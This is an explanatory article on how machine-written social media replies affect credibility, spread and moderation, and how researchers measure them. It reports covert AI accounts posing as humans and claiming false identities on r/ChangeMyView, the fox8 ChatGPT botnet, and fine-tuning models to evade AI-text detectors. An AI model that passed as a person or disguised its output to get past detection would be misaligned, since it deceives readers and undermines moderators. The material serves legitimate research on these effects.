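# How machine-written replies affect credibility, spread and moderation on social networks, and how to measure it

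## What synthetic replies are and what counts as their effect

On most social networks, anyone can reply publicly to a post, and the replies form a thread beneath it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of these replies. A synthetic reply is a comment or reply that a language model wrote, regardless of who posted it. The post it appears under is the target post, and the reply's stance is whether it supports or opposes that post.

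People who study synthetic replies mostly want to know how they affect readers' belief in the post, how far the post spreads, the discussion underneath and moderators' work. These effects are hard to isolate because a synthetic reply differs from an empty comment section in several ways at once. It is a reply, it usually takes a side, it was written by a machine, and it is sometimes labelled as such. Any of these could influence a reader, so a study that only compares posts that have synthetic replies with posts that have none measures a mixture of their effects.

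### Three ways a synthetic reply arrives

A disclosed AI account is one that a model runs openly. The best-known example is Grok, xAI's assistant, which answers publicly on X (formerly Twitter) when a user tags it. A user replies to a claim with the tag and a question such as "Is this true?", and Grok answers in the thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer, and about four in five requests came inside existing threads. Strictly speaking, Grok replies to the tagged request, but Bobek and colleagues treated the post the user was asking about as the target, which is sensible because that post's credibility is at stake.

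Other disclosed accounts reply without being summoned, such as CommentRobot on the Chinese network Weibo. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), which spells the name Comment Robert, describes it entering discussions that included highly personal stories. Who picks the post matters when measuring effects, and here the operator's software picks it, whereas a curious user picks the posts Grok replies to.

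A covert bot is an automated account that passes as a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts, without users' knowledge, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive that the forum's moderators later released, which holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. For each target post, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies, a language model judged them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. In 42.9% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a professional or a survivor of some experience.

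Most covert bots have more mundane motives. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, on the removal of 42,000 accounts that automated their replies with chatbots. He wrote that most of them were posting commentary about artificial intelligence to build an audience and collect promotion fees from AI companies. Covert bots don't always address people. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, an August 2023 blog post from the Observatory on Social Media, describes over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT and replied to each other.

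X distinguishes disclosed from covert automation in its rules for developers. An automated account must switch on an "Automated" label and name its operator in its biography, and X must approve AI-generated replies in advance. The label appears under the account's name on its profile, so a reader who never opens the profile could miss it even when the account follows the rules.

The remaining kind is the AI-assisted reply, which a model drafts and a person posts under their own name. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five on a purpose-built site and gave some groups a tool that offered ready-made replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing. Participants chose the stance of a model-written reply by picking one of these suggestions. Of the 1,197 suggestions they picked, 48.6% were agreeing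 and 21.4% were disagreeing.

The definition is less clear when people write with a model's help. In other groups, Møller and colleagues gave participants a chatbot to consult while they wrote, and only 13 to 16% of the finished comments overlapped directly with its text. A comment is a synthetic reply if someone pastes in the model's paragraph and fixes a comma, but not if they ask the model for facts and then write the comment unaided. Other cases fall between these two, so researchers have to state where they draw the line.

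### How a thread reaches a reader

A posted reply may reach few readers. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median Grok reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or answers.

Much of this depends on the order in which replies appear. X tells users that replies may not be in chronological order and that a reply can rise because the post's author answered it, the reader follows its writer, or its writer pays for X Premium. X's more technical page, *Conversations Recommendations*, explains that when a user opens a post, the system fetches candidate replies and, if there are more than 3,200, keeps the 800 that a search model ranks highest. It then predicts how likely the viewer is to like, answer, repost, mute or report each reply, and combines these predictions into a weighted average, with weights that X tunes to increase the time people spend on the site. Replies from accounts the viewer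 follows and replies the author has answered come first, followed by those from verified accounts and then all others. Within each group, replies are ordered by score. Users can also sort replies by "Latest" or "Likes".

Facebook works similarly. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes a thread that opens with comments by the viewer, their friends and the post's author, then ranks the rest by relevance and popularity, pushing down likely spam. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, LinkedIn now marks suspected AI comments as less valuable when it sorts a thread by "most relevant", and its chief product officer reported that views of such comments fell by more than 20% during tests. The same synthetic reply could therefore have a different effect on LinkedIn depending on whether a researcher posted it before or after that change.

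Most networks show a comment count beside each post, and readers see it before they read any replies. (On X, the count includes only direct replies, not replies to those replies.) Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, could observe the count's effect because comments on Facebook advertisements stay hidden until a user clicks. In their experiment on about one million Facebook users, comments under a post raised the share of people who clicked to expand it by about 0.05 percentage points, from a base of 0.25%. Whether the comments supported or attacked the post made no difference, because users had not yet read them. Ranking systems also treat replies as a sign of interest, so a reply can bring a post new viewers who never look at the thread.

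Researchers therefore have to choose whether to average a reply's effect over the people who read it or everyone who saw the post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a certain reply lowers a person's rating of the post by 0.6 points, but only one viewer in ten opens the thread and the other nine are unaffected. Averaged over everyone who saw the post, the reply lowers the rating by 0.06 points. A survey experiment that shows every participant the reply and an experiment on the live platform can therefore both be right, even though the first will find an effect of 0.6 and the second about 0.06.

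### Four outcomes

Perceived credibility is how believable readers judge a post, its source or its claim to be, whether or not it is true. A fall in credibility is therefore good if the post is false and bad if it is true. Truth discernment is how often a person calls true news real, minus how often they call false news real. Credibility can change while discernment stays the same. Suppose readers accept 70% of true stories and 30% of false ones, and sceptical replies under every story lower these figures to 60% and 20%. Readers now find both kinds of story less credible, but discernment stays at 40 percentage points because they are no better at telling true from false.

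Spread is how far a post travels, measured in reposts, views or the size of the chain of reposts. Average spread can be misleading because a few posts account for most of the total. Engagement, which covers visible or logged actions such as likes and comments, is similarly skewed. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million LinkedIn posts in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. The medians were 66 reactions and 5 comments per post, while the top 1% of posts each drew at least 5,074 reactions and comments combined.

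Conversation means what people go on to write to one another, including how much they write, how long their comments are, and how civil and good those comments are. Møller and colleagues found that comments averaged 28.6 words in groups with a chatbot and 18.8 in groups without AI, but participants thought the comments in the chatbot groups were less informative. Whether this counts as more conversation or worse conversation depends on whether we measure length or perceived informativeness.

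Moderation work consists of finding bad replies, judging them, removing them and hearing appeals. Reddit says it detects about 25,000 new bot-made posts and comments a day, according to InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026). Mistakes add to the work because a person or a system has to review the appeals. Search Engine Journal reports that during X's campaign against chatbot spam, one user received a spam notice in error, asked for a review and got the account back about twelve hours later.

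Replies can improve one outcome while worsening another. Donati and Song ran an experiment on posts from a racial justice campaign. Posts with opposing comments received roughly 43% more comments, reactions and shares than posts with no comments. In a companion survey, similar opposing comments cut donations to the organisation behind the posts by 7.2%. A campaign manager who looked only at engagement would conclude that the opposing comments had helped the campaign.

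### Why a plain comparison misleads

The obvious way to find the effect of synthetic replies on spread is to compare reposts of posts that have them with reposts of posts that do not. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what can happen.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 1,000 are popular and get 200 reposts each, while the other 9,000 get 5 each. Bots target large audiences, so they reply to half of the popular posts but only 5% of the ordinary ones. Their replies have no effect on reposts. The posts with bot replies are then 500 popular ones and 450 ordinary ones, with an average of about 108 reposts. The posts without bot replies are 500 popular ones and 8,550 ordinary ones, with an average of about 16. Posts with bot replies therefore get nearly seven times as many reposts on average, but the entire difference comes from which posts the bots replied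 to.

It helps to write this down. Let Y₁ be the number of reposts a post would get with a synthetic reply beneath it, and Y₀ the number it would get without. For any one post only one of the two ever comes to pass. The raw gap between the groups then splits into two parts:

raw gap = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) among posts with a synthetic reply + (average Y₀ among posts with one − average Y₀ among posts without one)

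The part before the plus sign is the effect. The part after it is confounding, the difference that would have existed anyway. In the invented case, the effect is 0 and the confounding is about 92 reposts.

Real bots do target popular posts. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), developers ran scripts that instantly sent AI-written replies to popular posts until X restricted automated replies in February 2026. The practice is older than language models. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) found that accounts that looked automated replied to and mentioned users with large followings, and joined in early as an article went viral. People do this too. *Characterizing the Anti-Vaxxers' Reply Behavior on Social Media* (2021) found that opponents of vaccination were more likely to reply to posts with more retweets and to users with more followers.

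Dispute, like popularity, biases comparisons between posts with and without a Grok reply. People call in Grok when a post looks doubtful, and doubtful posts fare differently from others even without a reply. Bobek and colleagues found that 9.98% of the posts users asked Grok to verify also received at least one Community Note, a context note that X users write and rate and that appears under the post. The figure was 0.57% for posts where the request was just casual chat. Comparing the credibility of posts with and without a Grok reply would therefore mean comparing suspicious posts with ordinary ones. Timing also biases the comparison, because the median request to Grok came 5.18 hours after the thread began, and a post that people are still arguing over five hours later has already stayed active longer than most.

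Statistical adjustment can remove part of this problem, for example by comparing posts from accounts with similar followings, or posts that had the same number of reposts when the reply arrived. It cannot account for differences that no data set records, such as a good joke or a story that broke that morning. Adjustment can also introduce error. The reply may have caused some of a post's likes, so adjusting for the final number of likes can remove part of the effect under study.

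Random assignment removes this confounding by letting chance decide which posts, or which readers, get the reply. Chance is unrelated to a post's popularity or doubtfulness, so the groups have the same Y₀ on average and the confounding term is zero, apart from chance differences. Each condition to which an experiment assigns people or posts is called an arm. Donati and Song used four arms: the same Facebook posts with no comments, with supportive comments, with opposing comments, or with one of each. They also hid new comments as they came in, so that what one user wrote would not reach the next. This prevented spillover, in which a treatment given to one person or post changes the outcome of another. Where people are bound to influence each other, researchers usually randomise whole groups, as Møller and colleagues did with their groups of five.

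### The contrasts

Randomisation makes a difference between arms trustworthy, but researchers still have to choose which difference to measure. A contrast is the pair of conditions whose difference defines the effect, and studies in this field mostly use five contrasts.

The crudest comparison is between any reply and no reply, and it is usually what people have in mind when they ask what bots do to a platform. Donati and Song found that comments raised overall engagement by 0.065 percentage points, or 13%, across all their comment conditions. But a reply also agrees, disagrees or goes off topic, so an experiment with only hostile replies cannot separate the effect of being answered from the effect of being contradicted.

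To separate those, a study compares opposing replies with supporting ones. In the Facebook experiment, supportive comments led people to expand the post but did little else, and the extra comments, shares and clicks came with the opposing ones. Every comment in that experiment came from a real user, so getting the same pattern from a covert bot would not show an effect specific to machines.

The authorship contrast tests whether machine authorship itself has an effect by comparing machine-written replies with human-written ones matched for stance, length and tone. The matching is tedious but matters a great deal, as a study of LinkedIn posts shows. Wu and colleagues used software that scores how far AI shaped a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that a rise of 0.1 in a post's score was associated with 1.5% more engagement, compared with other posts by the same author. But the AI-assisted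 posts were also longer and had fewer links. Ten features of this sort accounted for 92.4% of the association, and length alone accounted for 59.9%. With all ten held constant, the score had no detectable association with engagement (coefficient 0.01, standard error 0.013), though a small association with the number of comments remained. Replies raise the same problem, and differences in tone add to it. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView cited outside sources more, drew on personal experience less, and were more combative than human debaters there.

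A fair objection to matching is that length and fluency are part of what machines bring, so matching on them removes the thing people worry about. The objection is right if the aim is to learn what happens when bots take over the replies that people used to write, and such a study should use the unmatched contrast. The matched contrast tests whether any effect remains once the visible differences are gone. There is some reason to expect little, because readers cannot see who wrote a reply. Without a label, authorship can affect them only through the words themselves or through a guess about who wrote them.

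Comparing responses to the same reply with and without an authorship label separates the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it from the effect of who actually did. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from what the label leads readers to think. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, using awards instead of replies. Accounts that appeared to be human and accounts that appeared to be bots gave users symbolic awards, with the same set of stated reasons. The awards did not make users more active, and could even reduce activity when a bot explained that the recipient had won a random draw. The effect of a bot's identity may therefore depend on the message that comes with it, so testing one label on one text is weak evidence for a general claim.

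The unlabelled arm is also not fully neutral, because readers may already suspect that a machine wrote the reply. In the groups of Møller and colleagues where nobody had AI tools, participants still believed that 13.8% of the others were using them. Where tools were available, the figure was 37.7 to 43.6%. A label can only add to existing suspicion, so the same label should have less effect as suspicion grows. For a cleaner comparison, a study might add an arm with replies written by people and labelled as such.

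The last contrast is many replies against few. Machine replies cost little to produce, so a model that argues no better than a person can still post thirty of them, and comparing one machine reply with one human reply can't detect the effect of that volume. More replies also mean more text, more apparent people and a higher reply count. Posting the same three paragraphs from one account in one arm and from three accounts in another would help separate these effects.

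### A worked example

Suppose readers in a study see the same news post in one of five versions, assigned at random, and rate its credibility from 1 to 7. The ratings below are invented and assumed to have no sampling error.

| What appears under the post | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| No reply | 5.0 |
| One opposing reply written by a person | 4.4 |
| One opposing reply written by a machine, unlabelled | 4.3 |
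| The same machine reply, labelled as AI | 4.6 |
| Three opposing machine replies, unlabelled | 3.9 |

One human objection lowers the post's rating from 5.0 to 4.4, so the effect of having an opposing reply present is −0.6. If a machine-written objection of matched length and tone replaces it, the rating is 4.3, so the effect of authorship is −0.1. Labelling the machine-written reply raises the rating from 4.3 to 4.6, so the effect of the label is +0.3. Going from one unlabelled machine-written reply to three lowers the rating from 4.3 to 3.9, so the effect of volume is −0.4.

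The sign of the label effect is easy to misread. Once the label revealed the reply's source, readers took its objection less seriously, and the post it attacked regained some credibility. This helped readers if the post was true, but made a correction less effective if the post was false.

Careless writers could draw three different conclusions from this table, all from correct subtraction. One could compare the labelled machine reply with no reply and conclude that AI replies lower trust in news by 0.4. That figure combines the effects of the presence of a reply (−0.6), machine authorship (−0.1) and the label (+0.3). Another could compare the labelled machine reply with the human reply and conclude that AI replies leave trust 0.2 higher than human ones do, which combines the effects of authorship and the label. A third could compare the unlabelled machine reply with the human reply, a difference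 of −0.1, and conclude that authorship hardly matters.

The design also can't show how much of the −0.6 comes from the presence of a reply and how much from its stance, because every reply opposes the post. Adding an arm with one supporting human reply would help separate the two. If that arm scored 5.1, the difference between opposing and supporting replies would be −0.7, and the difference between a supporting reply and none would be +0.1. This would suggest that disagreement caused the drop and the mere presence of a reply had almost no effect. If the new arm scored 4.5 instead, this would suggest that readers rate a post lower for having any reply at all.

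The volume figure also needs a human comparison. Three human replies might also have produced a score of about 3.9. The −0.4 would then be an effect of pile-ups in general, and machines would matter only because they make pile-ups easy to produce.

### The effect on a whole platform

All the comparisons so far are between posts, or between readers, on one platform at one time. Any effect that synthetic replies have had on the platform as a whole is present in every group, so the differences between groups don't include it.

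Suppose the post that scored 5.0 with no reply would have scored 5.3 on a network free of bots, because readers there had not learned to distrust what they scroll past. Suppose also that one machine reply lowers the score by 0.7 points on either network. The experiment would correctly measure an effect of −0.7. It would miss the 0.3 points lost to general distrust, because readers in the no-reply arm were already distrustful when the study began.

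Some evidence suggests that such wider effects exist. Møller and colleagues report that once AI entered a thread, the later conversation got worse, even among participants who were not using the tools. They observed this in groups of five during ten-minute discussions. No one knows how the effect scales to a network with hundreds of millions of users over years.

Adding up single-post effects can instead overstate the effect on the whole network. If a reply moves one post up the feed, another moves down, and people have no more time to read than before. Even if an experiment found that replies raise the spread of the posts that get them by 13%, giving replies to every post might leave total spread roughly unchanged.

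Measuring the platform-wide effect requires either comparing whole communities with and without synthetic replies or studying a moment when the supply of such replies suddenly changes. X's February 2026 restriction looks like such a moment, but PiunikaWeb reports that enterprise customers were exempt and that Bier presented the restriction as the first step in a larger campaign against bots. A comparison of X before and after that date would therefore also include the effects of later steps.

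## Telling which replies are machine-written

Most of these comparisons require knowing which replies a machine wrote. Researchers who run an experiment can know this for certain, but those who collect replies from a live platform usually have to infer it. Their mistakes distort estimates of how common machine-written replies are and how much effect they have.

### When the source reveals the author

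Researchers can identify machine-written replies most reliably by generating them themselves, because they then have a record of the text. But the comments they collect as human examples may also include machine-written ones, especially if they come from a recent thread, such as one from 2026. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using Reddit comments from 2018 or earlier, but acknowledges that its newer Telegram messages may include automated ones.

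An openly automated account is almost as reliable, which is why some studies of conversation use Grok or CommentRobot. Such accounts may become more common, since X launched a tool in August 2026 that lets businesses build automated reply agents (Hutchinson, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, 2026). But results from disclosed accounts may not apply to covert bots, because readers can find out that a disclosed account is a machine. An "Automated" label could also cover software that posts fixed templates without any language model.

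Covert bots sometimes reveal themselves by posting a chatbot's refusal messages. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used in refusals. They found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so treating every match as a bot would have been wrong about three times in four. Some of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer picked out every account that did so and arrived at a network of 1,140 bots, which they named fox8.

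This method finds only careless operators, since a simple keyword filter would have caught the phrase before posting. It also gives a skewed picture of what bots write. Requests for harmful or negative content produced 81% of fox8's 1,205 self-revealing tweets, but such requests are overrepresented because chatbots are most likely to refuse them.

Researchers can also look at how accounts behave. Pairs of fox8 accounts were about twelve times as likely to be linked by a reply as pairs of other accounts that had posted the phrase. Yet Botometer, a tool that scores individual accounts on more than 1,000 features, missed nearly all of the fox8 bots when Yang and Menczer tried it. Behaviour also can't show who wrote the text, because a bot can repost what people wrote, and an account that behaves like a person may belong to someone who uses AI to help write replies.

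### Text classifiers and short replies

If the account shows no signs of automation, researchers have only the text to examine. A text classifier scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT, need no labelled examples and instead use a language model to check whether a text's words are more predictable than plausible alternatives, which is typical of machine writing.

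A common measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

Short replies are hard to classify because each word carries little evidence. In a simplified model where every word is an equal and independent clue, the gap between typical human and machine scores, relative to the noise, grows with the square root of the number of words. If 20 words give an AUC of 0.62, 200 words give about 0.83. Some replies, such as "thank you", contain almost no evidence because people and machines write them the same way.

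Trokhymovych and colleagues had language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then tested how well detectors identified machine-written messages of different lengths. On messages of up to 50 characters, the five detectors that had not been trained on this data had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.63. Above 150 characters, four of the five reached 0.72 to 0.79. The team's own best detector, which had been trained on such imitations, had an AUC of 0.92 on the short messages and 0.99 on the long ones.

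Most researchers deal with the problem by dropping short texts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) excludes samples under 70 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and still advises caution about its estimates for X, where posts averaged 125 tokens. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) kept only Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million. Pangram, a company that sells a widely used detector, doesn't count social media posts under 50 words. In Møller and colleagues' discussion groups, comments averaged under 30 words even when people had a chatbot's help, so a typical comment there would fall below all three cutoffs.

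Detectors are also less accurate on text unlike their training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best detector scored 0.97 on their own test messages but only 0.71 on tweets from fox8 and from human accounts. One earlier detector dropped from 0.999 on its original data to 0.62. Part of the drop may be because the test counts every fox8 tweet as machine-written, although Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT wrote them all.

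Pooling an account's messages makes detection much more accurate. With 20 messages per account, one of the team's detectors separated fox8 accounts from human ones with an AUC of about 0.97. Pooling is useful against prolific bots, but not for identifying a single reply that a person let a model draft. The figure is also optimistic, because the fox8 bots used a 2023 model and had already revealed themselves as bots.

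Operators can make machine-written replies harder to detect by fine-tuning the model (training it further). *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write human-like tweets cut detectors' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. Detectors also miss machine writing in long texts that nobody has tried to disguise. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on 105 web articles from sites known for AI-generated content. If machines did write all of them, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero about 30%. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that light editing makes detection harder still, and warns that some detectors often flag formulaic human writing.

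### How well people can tell

Unaided readers do little better than chance at spotting machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were machine-written and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who write with language models every day did much better on non-fiction, so they are the people to hire to label a sample by hand.

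In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whole discussions. They showed 203 people Reddit posts, each with two threads side by side, one real and one generated by a model, and asked which was human. Participants chose correctly in 61% of 1,205 judgements. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Their accuracy did not reliably improve with longer threads.

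In a forced choice between two items, the share of correct answers is equivalent to an AUC. People who read entire threads therefore did about as well as detectors did on messages of up to 50 characters that they weren't trained for. The people's task was easier than a normal reader's because they knew exactly one of the two threads was fake, and both models are now old.

Bouleimen and colleagues also asked participants which cues they had used, and analysed the answers of the 58 who got at least 80% right. Most of these mentioned style, especially a lack of sarcasm and humour. But many of the 58 may just have guessed well. Participants judged about six pairs each, and if everyone had had a 61% chance of judging each of six pairs correctly, about a quarter would have reached 80% by luck. The actual share was 29%. These cues need further testing before they are used to train annotators.

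Text-only posts seem to be the hardest to judge. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with images. Under the usual assumptions, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.73 and 0.98. Readers' guesses are therefore a poor way to find out who wrote a reply, but they are still worth collecting in an experiment because they show what readers believed.

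### Why many flags are wrong

Even a detector that seems accurate produces many false alarms when most replies are human. If a platform gets 100,000 replies a day and 10% are machine-written, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written replies and clears 95% of human ones would correctly flag 8,000 of the 10,000 machine-written replies. It would also wrongly flag 4,500 of the 90,000 human replies, so only 64% of its 12,500 flags would be right. The false flags are unfair to the people who wrote those replies and may take up moderators' time.

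The detector labels 87,500 replies as human-written, and 85,500 of these labels (97.7%) are correct. This percentage and the percentage of flags that are correct both depend on how common synthetic replies are. If only 1% of replies were synthetic, the same detector would flag 800 synthetic replies and 4,950 human-written ones, so 14% of its flags would be correct.

Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's detector gave to each account's tweets, and chose the threshold that best separated accounts in the fox8 botnet from an equal number of human ones. This threshold worked fairly well on those accounts, but it also labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored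 above the threshold.

### What the errors do to an estimated effect

Wrong labels also shrink the measured difference between human and synthetic replies. Suppose human replies on the platform above get 100 views on average and synthetic ones get 80, a true drop of 20%. The flagged group is 64% synthetic and 36% human, so it averages about 87 views. The cleared group is almost entirely human and averages 99.5. A researcher comparing the two groups would report a drop of about 12%.

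If the detector's errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that wrongly flagged human replies get as many views as other human replies and missed synthetic ones get as many as other synthetic ones, a simple formula holds:

observed gap = true gap × (share of flags that are right + share of clearances that are right − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.64 + 0.977 − 1, or about 0.62. The dilution gets much worse when synthetic replies are rare, even though the detector is the same:

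| Synthetic share of replies | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right | A true gap of 20 views looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 99.8% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 64% | 97.7% | 12.3 |
| 30% | 87% | 91.7% | 15.8 |

A researcher who knows the multiplier can divide the measured gap by it to estimate the true gap. With a multiplier of 0.62, this also makes the random error about 1.6 times as large, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one from perfect labels. The multiplier has to come from the same kind of replies, since a detector's advertised accuracy on news articles is a poor guide to its accuracy on comment threads.

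Dividing doesn't work when the detector's errors are related to the outcome. Suppose synthetic and human replies both average 10 likes, so there is no real difference, but the detector tends to mistake long human replies for machine writing. The 4,500 wrongly flagged replies average 20 likes because long replies are popular. The flagged group then averages 13.6 likes and the cleared group 9.5. A researcher would report that synthetic replies get 43% more likes, and a larger sample wouldn't fix the error. A detector that mistakes short thank-yous for machine writing could make synthetic replies look less popular than human ones.

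This risk applies to the LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues. Posts whose AI score was 0.1 higher were 3% longer than the same author's other posts, and posts twice as long got 24% more engagement. If the detector mistakes long, tidy human posts for AI-edited ones, some of the association between AI and engagement comes from those errors. Wu and colleagues checked the score by comparing recent posts with posts from 2012 to 2022, and the recent ones scored 0.91 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d). This is good evidence that the score picks up AI use, but it doesn't show that the errors are unrelated to length.

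LinkedIn posts from 2019 could provide a stricter test, because hardly anyone was using a language model to write them then. If high-scoring posts from that year also got more engagement, the detector must be responding to something else that readers like.

Errors can also depend on the writer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and real AI use could explain some of it. But if a detector flags one group of writers more often, any difference in how readers treat that group will look like an effect of AI. A hand-checked sample should therefore include both flagged and cleared replies, and be large enough to compare error rates across reply lengths and groups of writers.

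### How common synthetic replies are

In November 2026, shortly before Georgia's election for governor, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported an analysis by Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation. Cyabra said that during periods that included debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic. This figure is a peak and covers only conversations about one race.

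It also classifies replies by the type of account that posted them, not by who wrote the text. Someone using a false name and a stolen photo may type every word of a reply, and a genuine voter may paste in ChatGPT's answer. The synthetic share could therefore be well below one in four, or above it. Cyabra found hundreds of accounts with signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, but did not identify who ran them.

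X's figures count accounts. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) covers its July purge. In August, X announced finding 200,000 inauthentic accounts, of which about 200 posted against AI data centres, according to Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026). A Clemson University researcher checked the accounts that X had blamed for the opposition to data centres and found that most had no engagement, as Stan reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (2026). One account can post thousands of replies or none, so these totals can't be converted into a share of replies, let alone of the replies people read.

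Between April and June 2026, Pangram scanned about a million posts and replies that appeared on the screens of volunteers using its browser extension. PPC Land reports that 98.1% of the Reddit replies were human-written, while 11.6% of top-level Reddit posts were AI-written. On X, according to The Decoder, 9% of posts between 50 and 250 words were fully AI-generated, as were 29% of longer ones. The X figures are for posts in general, not replies specifically.

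The reliability of the remaining 1.9% of Reddit replies flagged as machine-written depends on the false alarm rate. Pangram puts that rate at one in 10,000, which would make nearly all of the flags right, but a rate of one in 100 for Reddit replies would make about half of them wrong. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the company's figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible for the texts Pangram scanned, but it scanned nothing under 50 words, and the machine-written share of short replies could be higher or lower.

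Length also affects comparisons between posts and replies. Top-level LinkedIn posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but comments were slightly more likely to be AI-generated than posts of the same length. On Reddit, posts were still 5.25 times as likely as replies to be AI-generated after Pangram accounted for length.

La Cava and colleagues looked at 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted a comment as synthetic only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. The highest monthly share they found was 8.46%, on r/teenagers in February 2023, while r/politics never exceeded 1.28%. Both figures are peaks, so typical monthly shares were lower. They probably missed many synthetic comments because their threshold was so strict.

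All of these are shares of flagged text, which are not the same as shares of synthetic text. In the worked example, the detector flags 12.5% of replies when only 10% are synthetic. If its error rates are known, the correction is simple:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of synthetic replies caught − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version for web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They combined two detectors, estimated false alarms from pages that predate ChatGPT, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They concluded that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate doesn't cover replies, but the method could work for them if false alarms were estimated from old replies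 of similar length on the same network.

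## Choosing where to run a study and what consent it needs

Researchers who produce the synthetic replies themselves don't need a detector, but they have to choose where to show the replies. That choice determines which comparisons they can make, which outcomes they can observe and whose permission they need.

### The main settings

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares seven study settings on nine properties, including realism, control and how easily researchers can meet ethical and legal rules. The table covers six of the settings, with rough cost estimates. The seventh, an experiment that a platform runs on its own users, gives the most control over a real network but requires the company's agreement.

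| Setting | What researchers can randomise | Outcomes they can observe | Realism lost | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with screenshots | Every detail of the thread | Stated beliefs and intentions | No scrolling, friends or real sharing | Lowest: a few dollars per person |
| Mock network with live participants | The thread, the tools and who talks to whom | What people write, click and share on the site | Strangers, short sessions, no reputation at stake | A working site, plus pay for whole groups |
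| Browser extension | What each participant sees on the real site | Clicks, viewing time and answers to short questions | Mostly desktop users who volunteer | Programmers, servers and tens of dollars per person |
| Replies posted on a live platform | Which posts get a reply, and its wording | Public reactions | Very little, but the platform decides who sees the reply | Little money, but high ethical and legal risk |
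| Network with an open protocol | Apps, feeds and labels for people who opt in | Public activity, plus reading behaviour in the researchers' app | A smaller network with its own kind of user | Probably months of programming, plus hosting |
| Simulation | Everything | Everything the simulated users do | No people | Computing and programming |

Condom-Tibau and colleagues advocate open networks and scored the settings by their own judgement, so their scores are more useful as a checklist than as measurements. Their main conclusion, that settings that give researchers tight control tend to be artificial, is still convincing.

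The outcome being measured should usually decide where to run a study. Credibility is a belief, so researchers have to ask people about it, and a survey does that well. A survey can also test many matched versions of a reply cheaply. At $12 an hour, a ten-minute survey costs $2 per person, or $4,000 for 2,000 people before the recruitment company's fee. But spread depends on what people and their followers actually do, and a survey can only record whether people say they would share a post.

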